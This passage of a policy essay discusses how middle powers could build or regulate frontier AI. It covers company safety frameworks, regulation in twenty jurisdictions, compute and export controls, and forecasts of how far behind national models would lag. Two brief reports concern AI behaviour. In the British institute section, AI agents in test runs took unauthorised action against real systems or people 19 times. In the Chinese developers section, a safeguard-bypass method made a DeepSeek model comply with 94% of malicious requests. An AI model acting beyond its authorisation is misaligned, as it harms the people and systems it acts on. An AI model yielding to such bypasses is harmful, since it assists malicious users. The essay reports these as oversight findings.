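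The following month Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, its biggest model, and rated it the best open model for several kinds of business work, including cybersecurity. Customers could download it by 29 October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Most frameworks include a threshold for hacking, but Mistral had published none when outside reviewers last checked, four months earlier.

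European law may eventually get a safety framework from Mistral, which the Seoul promise did not. The company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires a developer whose model poses systemic risk to give such a framework to the Commission's AI Office. Mistral has enough chips to reach the Act's threshold for these models, 10²⁵ operations, but it may not have done so. Only about 49 billion of the new model's 1 trillion parameters are active at a time, so by the rule of thumb used above for Falcon 180B, the main training run would have needed about 34 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That is more than twice what DeepSeek reported using for its V3 model in 2024. Later rounds of training also count, so the model could be above or below the threshold.

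Even above the threshold, the AI Office would depend heavily on the developer's choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that companies still decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She wants a public list of such choices, so that outsiders could at least see and compare them.

Few test results are available for the six companies' later models. The published scores for K2 Think V2, which G42 helped build, do not show whether the model has reached G42's thresholds for biological weapons or hacking. The South Korean contest that removed Naver judged performance and originality.

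### How much the frameworks commit anyone to

Companies can easily publish frameworks that promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 frameworks published by late 2025, including those of Naver, G42 and Cohere. The team, from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, took 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and explained every score with quotations from the company's document.

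Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 75% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 25% and 50%, each would average 37.5%, but a company that copied the better practice on each would score 62.5%. For the real frameworks, this figure was 54%, three times the median, so the newness of the field does not fully explain the low scores.

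The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company can do more than it promised or break its promise. The researchers also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Still, leading companies had weaknesses as well as followers. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many wrote only that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause. The median company scored zero on having a senior executive responsible for risk, while G42 and Cohere each got 25% for mentioning a similar role.

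### Chinese developers

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by the time the list reached 20 companies in February 2025. METR found no framework from any of these three Chinese companies. Of the 11 American signatories, nine had published one. The exceptions were IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Inflection, which had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before the summit. Three of the six middle-power companies had published a framework, a higher share than the Chinese companies and a lower share than the American ones.

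China has binding AI rules, but they deal mainly with content. Developers must remove unlawful material, retrain the model if necessary, and report to the authorities. The government's guidance on wider AI risks is voluntary. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for severe risks in July 2025, but it does not bind commercial developers.

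The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares Chinese, American and European developers. Seven outside experts read the evidence on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protection for whistle-blowers, and graded each company in six areas. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+ and 0 for an F, and averaged them. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026.

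| Developer | Country | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | Yes | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | Yes | Yes | 0.65 |
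| DeepSeek | China | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | Yes | No | 0.33 |

The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and this affects the index a little. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Another is whether it answered the institute's own survey, and Mistral did not. But anyone can check that Mistral has no published framework.

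The Chinese companies did better on how their models behave than on what they publish. On safety benchmarks and real incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C-, ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral. The reviewers praised Alibaba for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave, but graded DeepSeek poorly. In September 2025 America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a common method of bypassing safeguards made a DeepSeek model comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

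### Leaders that withdrew their promises to pause

The leading companies have also weakened their commitments. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever other companies did. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 3.0, which dropped that promise, to February 2026. Anthropic now says only that it would consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. It argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued.

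That argument has some merit. A pause by one company would probably slow the field very little, and Anthropic added regular risk reports with outside review. But the change also benefits the company commercially, and the promise had been valuable because it did not depend on what anyone else did. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar promises. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic before the change, so its 34% may now be too high.

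California's law on frontier AI may have made this kind of retreat more attractive. A large developer can now be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, so promising less reduces that risk. There is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic.

Leading companies say they cannot stop because followers would overtake them, while the followers say they cannot accept strict rules until they have caught up. If governments accept both arguments, the rules will never apply to any company.

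Being behind therefore at most partly explains weak commitments. xAI and Meta both trail the leading American developers, yet between the winter and summer editions of the index Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Some followers never wrote a framework at all, and that failure does seem specific to followers. But Naver and G42, both far from the frontier, published theirs on time.

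Governments have kept asking for voluntary promises anyway. In November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France announced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). We can't learn much from Mistral's signature, since the company also signed the Seoul commitments.

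### Britain: a testing institute without legal powers

Britain helped to write the Seoul commitments and has no frontier developer of its own to protect. In November 2023 it opened the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test other countries' models. Its staff measure what models can do, attack their safeguards, and run experiments on whether they help people do harm that they could not do alone. Chatham House lists leadership in regulation as one way a middle power can gain influence, and the institute is probably the best example in AI.

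The institute can test only what companies choose to show it. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four leading developers agreed in 2023 to let it test models before release, but three of them had reportedly not done so by April 2024. Access has improved since, as the institute's work on Fable 5 showed. In July 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people 19 times in ten of its test runs. A regulator that only read developers' reports might never have found this out.

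But the institute cannot block a model, and its access depends on Washington as well as on the developers. The June 2026 order barred all foreign nationals, which on its face included the institute's staff.

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to write binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He indicated that these international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter.

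This is related to catch-up pressure, but Britain was competing for investment by foreign developers, not trying to overtake them. The effect on the law was much the same, because the rules that would have given the institute some power do not exist.

### Japan: a promotion law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. In its summary, the Cabinet Office said the law was needed because the country lagged in developing and using AI and many people were worried about the technology. The Act sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but they cannot fine anyone. Companies have only a general responsibility to cooperate.

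The lack of penalties matters less in Japan than it would elsewhere. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, interviewed a Japanese expert who said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". When officials issued guidance on screening telecoms suppliers on national security grounds, the expert said, the companies understood which supplier it was aimed at.

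The government's 2026 rules for buying generative AI use this kind of pressure. Suppliers must complete checklists on testing, and officials must check a system before release and again after a major update to its model. A company that refuses loses the government as a customer. The rules don't apply to a developer that never sells to the state, and a foreign developer with most of its customers elsewhere has less reason to follow unwritten guidance. Guidance also works only if the ministry wants to give it. In the 1950s MITI used its influence over Chisso to keep the factory at Minamata running.

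### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues surveyed what middle powers require of general-purpose AI. They define a middle power as a jurisdiction without a frontier developer, and chose the European Union and 19 countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya and the UAE. Five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026 for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

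When a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded an absence, so their data distinguish a country with no rule from one nobody had examined. They found 101 relevant documents and 382 provisions, and recorded 205 absences. A language model helped extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

Binding law contains 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%. The EU has 26 of those 85 and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. The table gives the counts for some of the others.

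| Jurisdiction | Provisions | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 |
| India | 20 | 1 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 |
| France and Germany, domestic rules only | 15 | 0 |
| Israel | 8 | 0 |

Britain's 12 binding provisions come from laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on a company that builds a general-purpose model. Across the whole sample, 136 provisions deal with testing. Six of those are binding, and only two apply to model developers, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI Basic Act. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU. Ninety of the 136 allow a company or agency to test its own system.

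Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

These counts use one record for each section of a document, so a long, weak guideline can count for more than a short, strict law. The researchers took their four subjects largely from the EU's own approach, which favours the EU. They excluded defence and companies' voluntary promises, including the Seoul commitments. They also left out laws on AI in general, which would explain why Japan's 2025 Act does not appear as binding law.

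The main lesson about voluntary rules comes from the interviews and expert reviews, because the counts cover a rule's legal form but not whether anyone follows it. The UAE central bank's 2026 guidance on AI is formally advisory, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In Chile, commercial chatbots began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency only recommended it. In each case, as in Japan, the body giving advice already had power over the companies or could embarrass them. The governments behind the Seoul commitments had no such leverage over most signatories, although France had it over Mistral and Abu Dhabi had it over TII.

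Schwab and colleagues also raise the possibility that countries with an AI industry avoid strict rules, but say their data cannot settle it. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted the most demanding bills outside the EU, while Japan and Singapore, which have larger industries, prefer voluntary tools. However, the four bills have not passed, and a government finds it easier to propose strict duties when no local company would bear them. South Korea and the EU also fit the theory poorly, since both wrote binding duties for developers while paying to catch up. Both have since softened their rules, South Korea through a grace period and the EU through the Digital Omnibus.

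Those delays are visible because a law already existed. In Britain and Japan, the pressure came before there was any binding duty, and counting provisions cannot show why a government never wrote one. Only the reasons officials gave at the time can show that. British officials pointed to investment, and Japanese officials pointed to lagging behind.

Schwab and colleagues think governments can close the weakest point, the gap between testing and the power to act, without waiting for an international agreement. Britain could require models to pass its institute's tests before they can be sold there. A developer might then withhold its best model from a market of Britain's size, but a rule shared by several countries would make that less likely. This is a reasonable argument for putting international principles first, provided that a bill follows.

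## How far behind a middle-power model would be

Chinese companies are the only developers outside the United States that have come close to the AI frontier, so their record is the best guide to how close a middle power could get and how long it could stay there.

### The Chinese lag, in months

A follower's lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the follower's release of one about as good. Epoch AI measures this with an index that combines many test scores. Between 2023 and 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

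Most estimates of the gap for 2026 are shorter. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. But America's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on its own broader set of tests, so the estimated gap depends partly on who chooses the tests.

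In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building what a website's users see. K3 did much worse in hacking tests. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment with 41 tasks based on flaws in a browser component. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 tasks. The closed models ran without their safeguards, so ordinary users would not have seen such a wide gap.

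Reports that the gap has nearly vanished usually give it as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These figures can't be converted into months, because models with similar overall scores can differ greatly on the hardest tasks.

### How Chinese developers kept up

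Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier companies against dozens of strong Chinese ones. If one Chinese company stalls, another can produce the next good model. By contrast, South Korea's contest began with five teams and is down to three, and France has only Mistral.

Chinese developers also used much less computing power to train their models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, while xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 120 times as many. K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored 145 on Epoch's index, against Grok 4's 147. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in computing. Private AI investment was also much lower in China, at $12.4 billion in 2025 compared with about $286 billion in the United States,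 according to Stanford figures in Brookings (2026), though the Chinese figure leaves out much state money.

Some of the savings may have come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggests that K3's poor hacking results fit the accusation. This is plausible, because distillation can't copy skills that safeguards keep out of the stronger model's outputs. Nobody has established how much of K3's ability came from distillation.

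Finally, Chinese companies rented American chips that they could not import. Moonshot rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report.

### The November rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026 the United States tightened its chip export controls because, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), companies had used remote computing to get around them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also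 covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia B200 chip performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 36,000 units, so the limit is about 330 of these chips. That is a third of what each South Korean contest team received. Splitting the chips between sites does not avoid the limit, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

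Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Moving from six-month to yearly releases would raise the average age of the newest model from three months to six, adding three months to the lag. Other Chinese developers could fill some of the gaps between releases, but they face the same rule. Faisal reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and may now miss the first quarter of 2027.

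The rule also affects some middle powers directly. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences for advanced chips because the US government fears that buyers there will pass them on, although most purchases by American companies are exempt. Countries that plan to rely on free Chinese models also have reason to expect fewer of them.

### How much computing each effort could put into one model

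As in the estimate for South Korea's contest, training compute is the number of chips × each chip's useful speed × training time. Useful speed is the chip's advertised speed multiplied by its utilisation, the share of that speed it achieves in practice. For example, 10,000 chips with an advertised speed of 10¹⁶ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

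South Korea plans to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, so the example is close to a real project. Nvidia advertises a training speed of 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for each Rubin chip, which would give about 10²⁷ operations over the whole run. That speed applies to 4-bit numbers, which are usually too imprecise for a whole training run. With the 16-bit numbers that developers used for most older models, a Rubin chip runs at less than half the speed assumed in the example. The example is therefore a reasonable middle estimate.

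The table applies the same 90 days to other efforts. For Nvidia's older Blackwell chips, including the B200, it uses 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second after utilisation, the speed assumed for the South Korean contest.

| Effort | Chips | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One South Korean contest team | 1,000 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral's data centre near Paris | 13,800 | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| South Korea's frontier project | 10,000 Rubin chips | 3 × 10²⁶ |
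| Five planned EU centres, as pooled in *A Blueprint* | 500,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Leicht's $500 billion project | 3 million | 2 × 10²⁸ |

Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the largest in its data, which end in December 2025. South Korea's project could therefore do a training run more than half that size. But the largest runs are growing quickly, so the project is further behind than this comparison suggests.

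### From computing to time

GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023, and Grok 4 took 24 times as many in July 2025. This is growth of roughly fourfold a year. If the trend continues, a simple formula converts a shortage of computing into a lag:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing is ln(10) ÷ ln(4), or about 1.7 years, behind. If South Korea finishes its run at the end of 2027, the largest run in the world will by then use about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations, 46 times as many as South Korea's. By the same formula, South Korea would be 2.8 years behind. Its model would have used slightly less computing than xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025.

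The formula is much too pessimistic about the Chinese companies. Kimi K2 Thinking used 1/120th as much computing as Grok 4, so the formula implies a lag of about three and a half years. But on Epoch's index, it matched the level that OpenAI's o3 had reached about seven months earlier. Several things explain why the lag was shorter than the formula implies, and a middle power could count on only some of them.

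Suppose better algorithms cut the operations needed to train an equally good model threefold each year. A leader that also uses four times as much computing each year then advances as if its computing grew twelvefold. A follower that knows the same methods and has a tenth of the computing is ln(10) ÷ ln(12) years, or about 11 months, behind. South Korea's 2.8 years would fall to about 18 months. If South Korea learned the leaders' methods a year late, it would lose one year's threefold saving and be about two years behind. This is why Leicht wants to spend so much on hiring people from American companies.

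Experiments and customers also need chips. Leicht warns that widely quoted training costs for Chinese models leave out most of the spending, including failed trials, later rounds of training and the coding agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. If these other uses took three-quarters of South Korea's chips, its final training run would be a quarter of the size and its lag about seven months longer.

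Distillation helps only when the follower can use the stronger model. American companies have tightened their checks on customers, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that these companies and the US government are acting against the methods Chinese developers have long relied on. A middle power allied to the United States would have more to lose than Moonshot if an American company caught it distilling.

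The growth of the largest runs may also slow. Leicht sized his project to match the roughly 3 million chips that one major American developer has already scheduled. Even if that developer used all of them on a single 90-day run, it would fall behind the fourfold trend by early 2028. American companies can buy more chips, but probably not fast enough to sustain the trend until 2030. Slower growth would lengthen a lag measured in months, because the leaders would have passed any given level longer ago. But each month of lag would matter less, and a determined follower could close the gap in computing.

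### Is a trailing model worth having?

Leicht thinks middle powers cannot build frontier AI under normal conditions. They have less capital, energy, talent and computing power, and the data centres opening now result from decisions American companies made years ago. He says the most ambitious middle-power projects aim to match what America had last year. He also doubts that a new kind of AI will let them avoid the spending. He expects the search for new methods to need a lot of computing power too, and the leading companies have found several without losing their lead.

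Leicht makes a newer argument in *The Moonshot*, where he predicts that most workers at a frontier company in 2027 will be AI agents. A company with the best agents improves its next model faster, but a follower has to rent its agents from a competitor. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. If this is right, the follower would fall further behind even if its share of computing power stayed the same.

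Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that middle powers should build their own models anyway. Its author worked on the British government taskforce that rejected a national model, "BritGPT", but now worries that advice against national models resembles the World Bank's rejection of South Korean steel. He argues that governments should put access to American models first and keep a national model as a fallback that always works, which would also help them refuse a bad price. He does not think free models can serve as that fallback, because Alibaba released the latest two models in its Qwen series without their weights, and governments can't be sure that a Chinese model contains no hidden flaws.

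The comparison with steel is weak evidence of how quickly a middle power could catch up in AI. The steelmaker POSCO had lower costs than Japan's Nippon Steel by 1985, but steel technology changed slowly, and Japanese companies had taught POSCO how to make steel. The argument about bargaining is stronger, because a fallback model doesn't have to match the frontier to be useful in a negotiation.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* suggests that a coalition should fund a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive. But Leicht told 80,000 Hours that Washington would object to an open model four months behind, because it would give dangerous abilities to "every terrorist" and leave American companies only four months to sell each new model. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, would start with something cheaper, a coalition that pools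 its members' positions in the chip supply chain to bargain for access. If that failed, the coalition could build a model. This would test whether the members can stay together before anyone spends $500 billion, but the delay would make the later project more expensive.

### Speed and the frontier premium

How much a lag matters depends on how fast AI is progressing and what people use it for. In his interview with Reed, Leicht gave the example of a European company that discovers a new material a few months after an American one. If both need two years to start production, the delay hardly matters. But if automated factories shorten that to weeks, the American company can improve its product again before the European one starts production.

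*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, sets out four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the best systems are than free or cheap ones.

| | Slower progress | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Small premium** | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die |
| **Large premium** | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |

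In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies have systems that nobody can easily copy, they can block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington can then restrict the best models and has an incentive to do so. A fallback model two years behind would help little against an attacker with frontier tools, so a country's best protection would be to make something the United States needs. The study finds such leverage useful in almost every scenario. A trailing model is most useful when progress is slow and cheap models are nearly as good as the best, but a country then has the least need to build its own.

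The same lag in months is a bigger gap in ability when the frontier moves faster, and the frontier may already have sped up. It rose by a little under one point a month on Epoch's index between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In 2026, open-weight models were four months behind the frontier, a gap of eight points. At the earlier pace, the frontier would have taken about nine months to rise that much. If Epoch's scale has stayed the same, open-weight models are now fewer months behind but no closer in ability.

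*Xinhua's Frontier models not only route to AI capacity (2026)* reports that a United Nations scientific panel lists three routes for countries: using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building new ones. The panel says countries can adapt language models at modest cost with rented computing and good local data, and that investment is scarcest in data. This is sensible advice for a health ministry that needs a chatbot in a local language, but it doesn't help a defence ministry that needs the best tools for finding flaws in its own software, the task on which the tests of K3 showed the largest gap.

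### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

The forecasts below give the lag behind the best publicly available model at the end of each year, with a likely range in brackets. The central figures start from the arithmetic above, and the ranges reflect that the Chinese companies have done better than it suggests.

| Route | Condition | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country alone | A project like South Korea's, with its own weights and a budget renewed at the same size | 18 months (9–30) | 28 months (12–42) |
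| A pooled effort | Governments commit about $500 billion in 2027 and the United States lets the chips through | 12 months (5–18) | 6 months (0–15) |
| A follower using open weights | Someone keeps publishing strong open-weight models | 10 months (6–16) | 14 months (6–30) |

A single country falls further behind because a fixed budget buys a shrinking share of the computing used in the largest training run. If the same money buys 1.4 times as much computing each year while the largest run grows fourfold, the lag lengthens by about five months a year. South Korea could do better if private investors contributed as much as the ministry hopes, or if the developer hired people who knew the latest American methods. Motif placed tenth on an outside index with only about 1,000 state chips, which is a reason to take the shorter end of the range seriously. If Washington refused to license the chips,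 the lag would exceed the longer end.

The 2028 figure for the pooled effort assumes that about half a million chips are running by then. The effort's largest run would be six to 18 times smaller than the leader's, depending on whether the fourfold trend holds, which implies a lag of nine to 14 months. By 2030 the full 3 million chips could bring it close to the frontier, with perhaps a one-in-four chance of reaching it. These estimates depend on governments committing this much money in 2027, and the chance of that is perhaps one in twenty, although another cut-off, especially a longer one, would raise it. *A Blueprint* is more hopeful about a smaller effort, but Abecassis and colleagues also say that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment.

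The best open-weight models now trail the frontier by four to eight months. The follower's forecast adds about three months for adapting one and a little more for slower Chinese releases. This route is the cheapest and, in 2028, probably the closest to the frontier, but it depends most on decisions made in other countries. Moonshot and Z.ai could stop publishing weights once they need the revenue, or the November rule could slow them so much that nobody has a strong new model to publish. If American companies released better open models to win customers from China, the lag could stay under six months. South Korea could use this route only if it dropped the originality rule that eliminated Naver from the contest.
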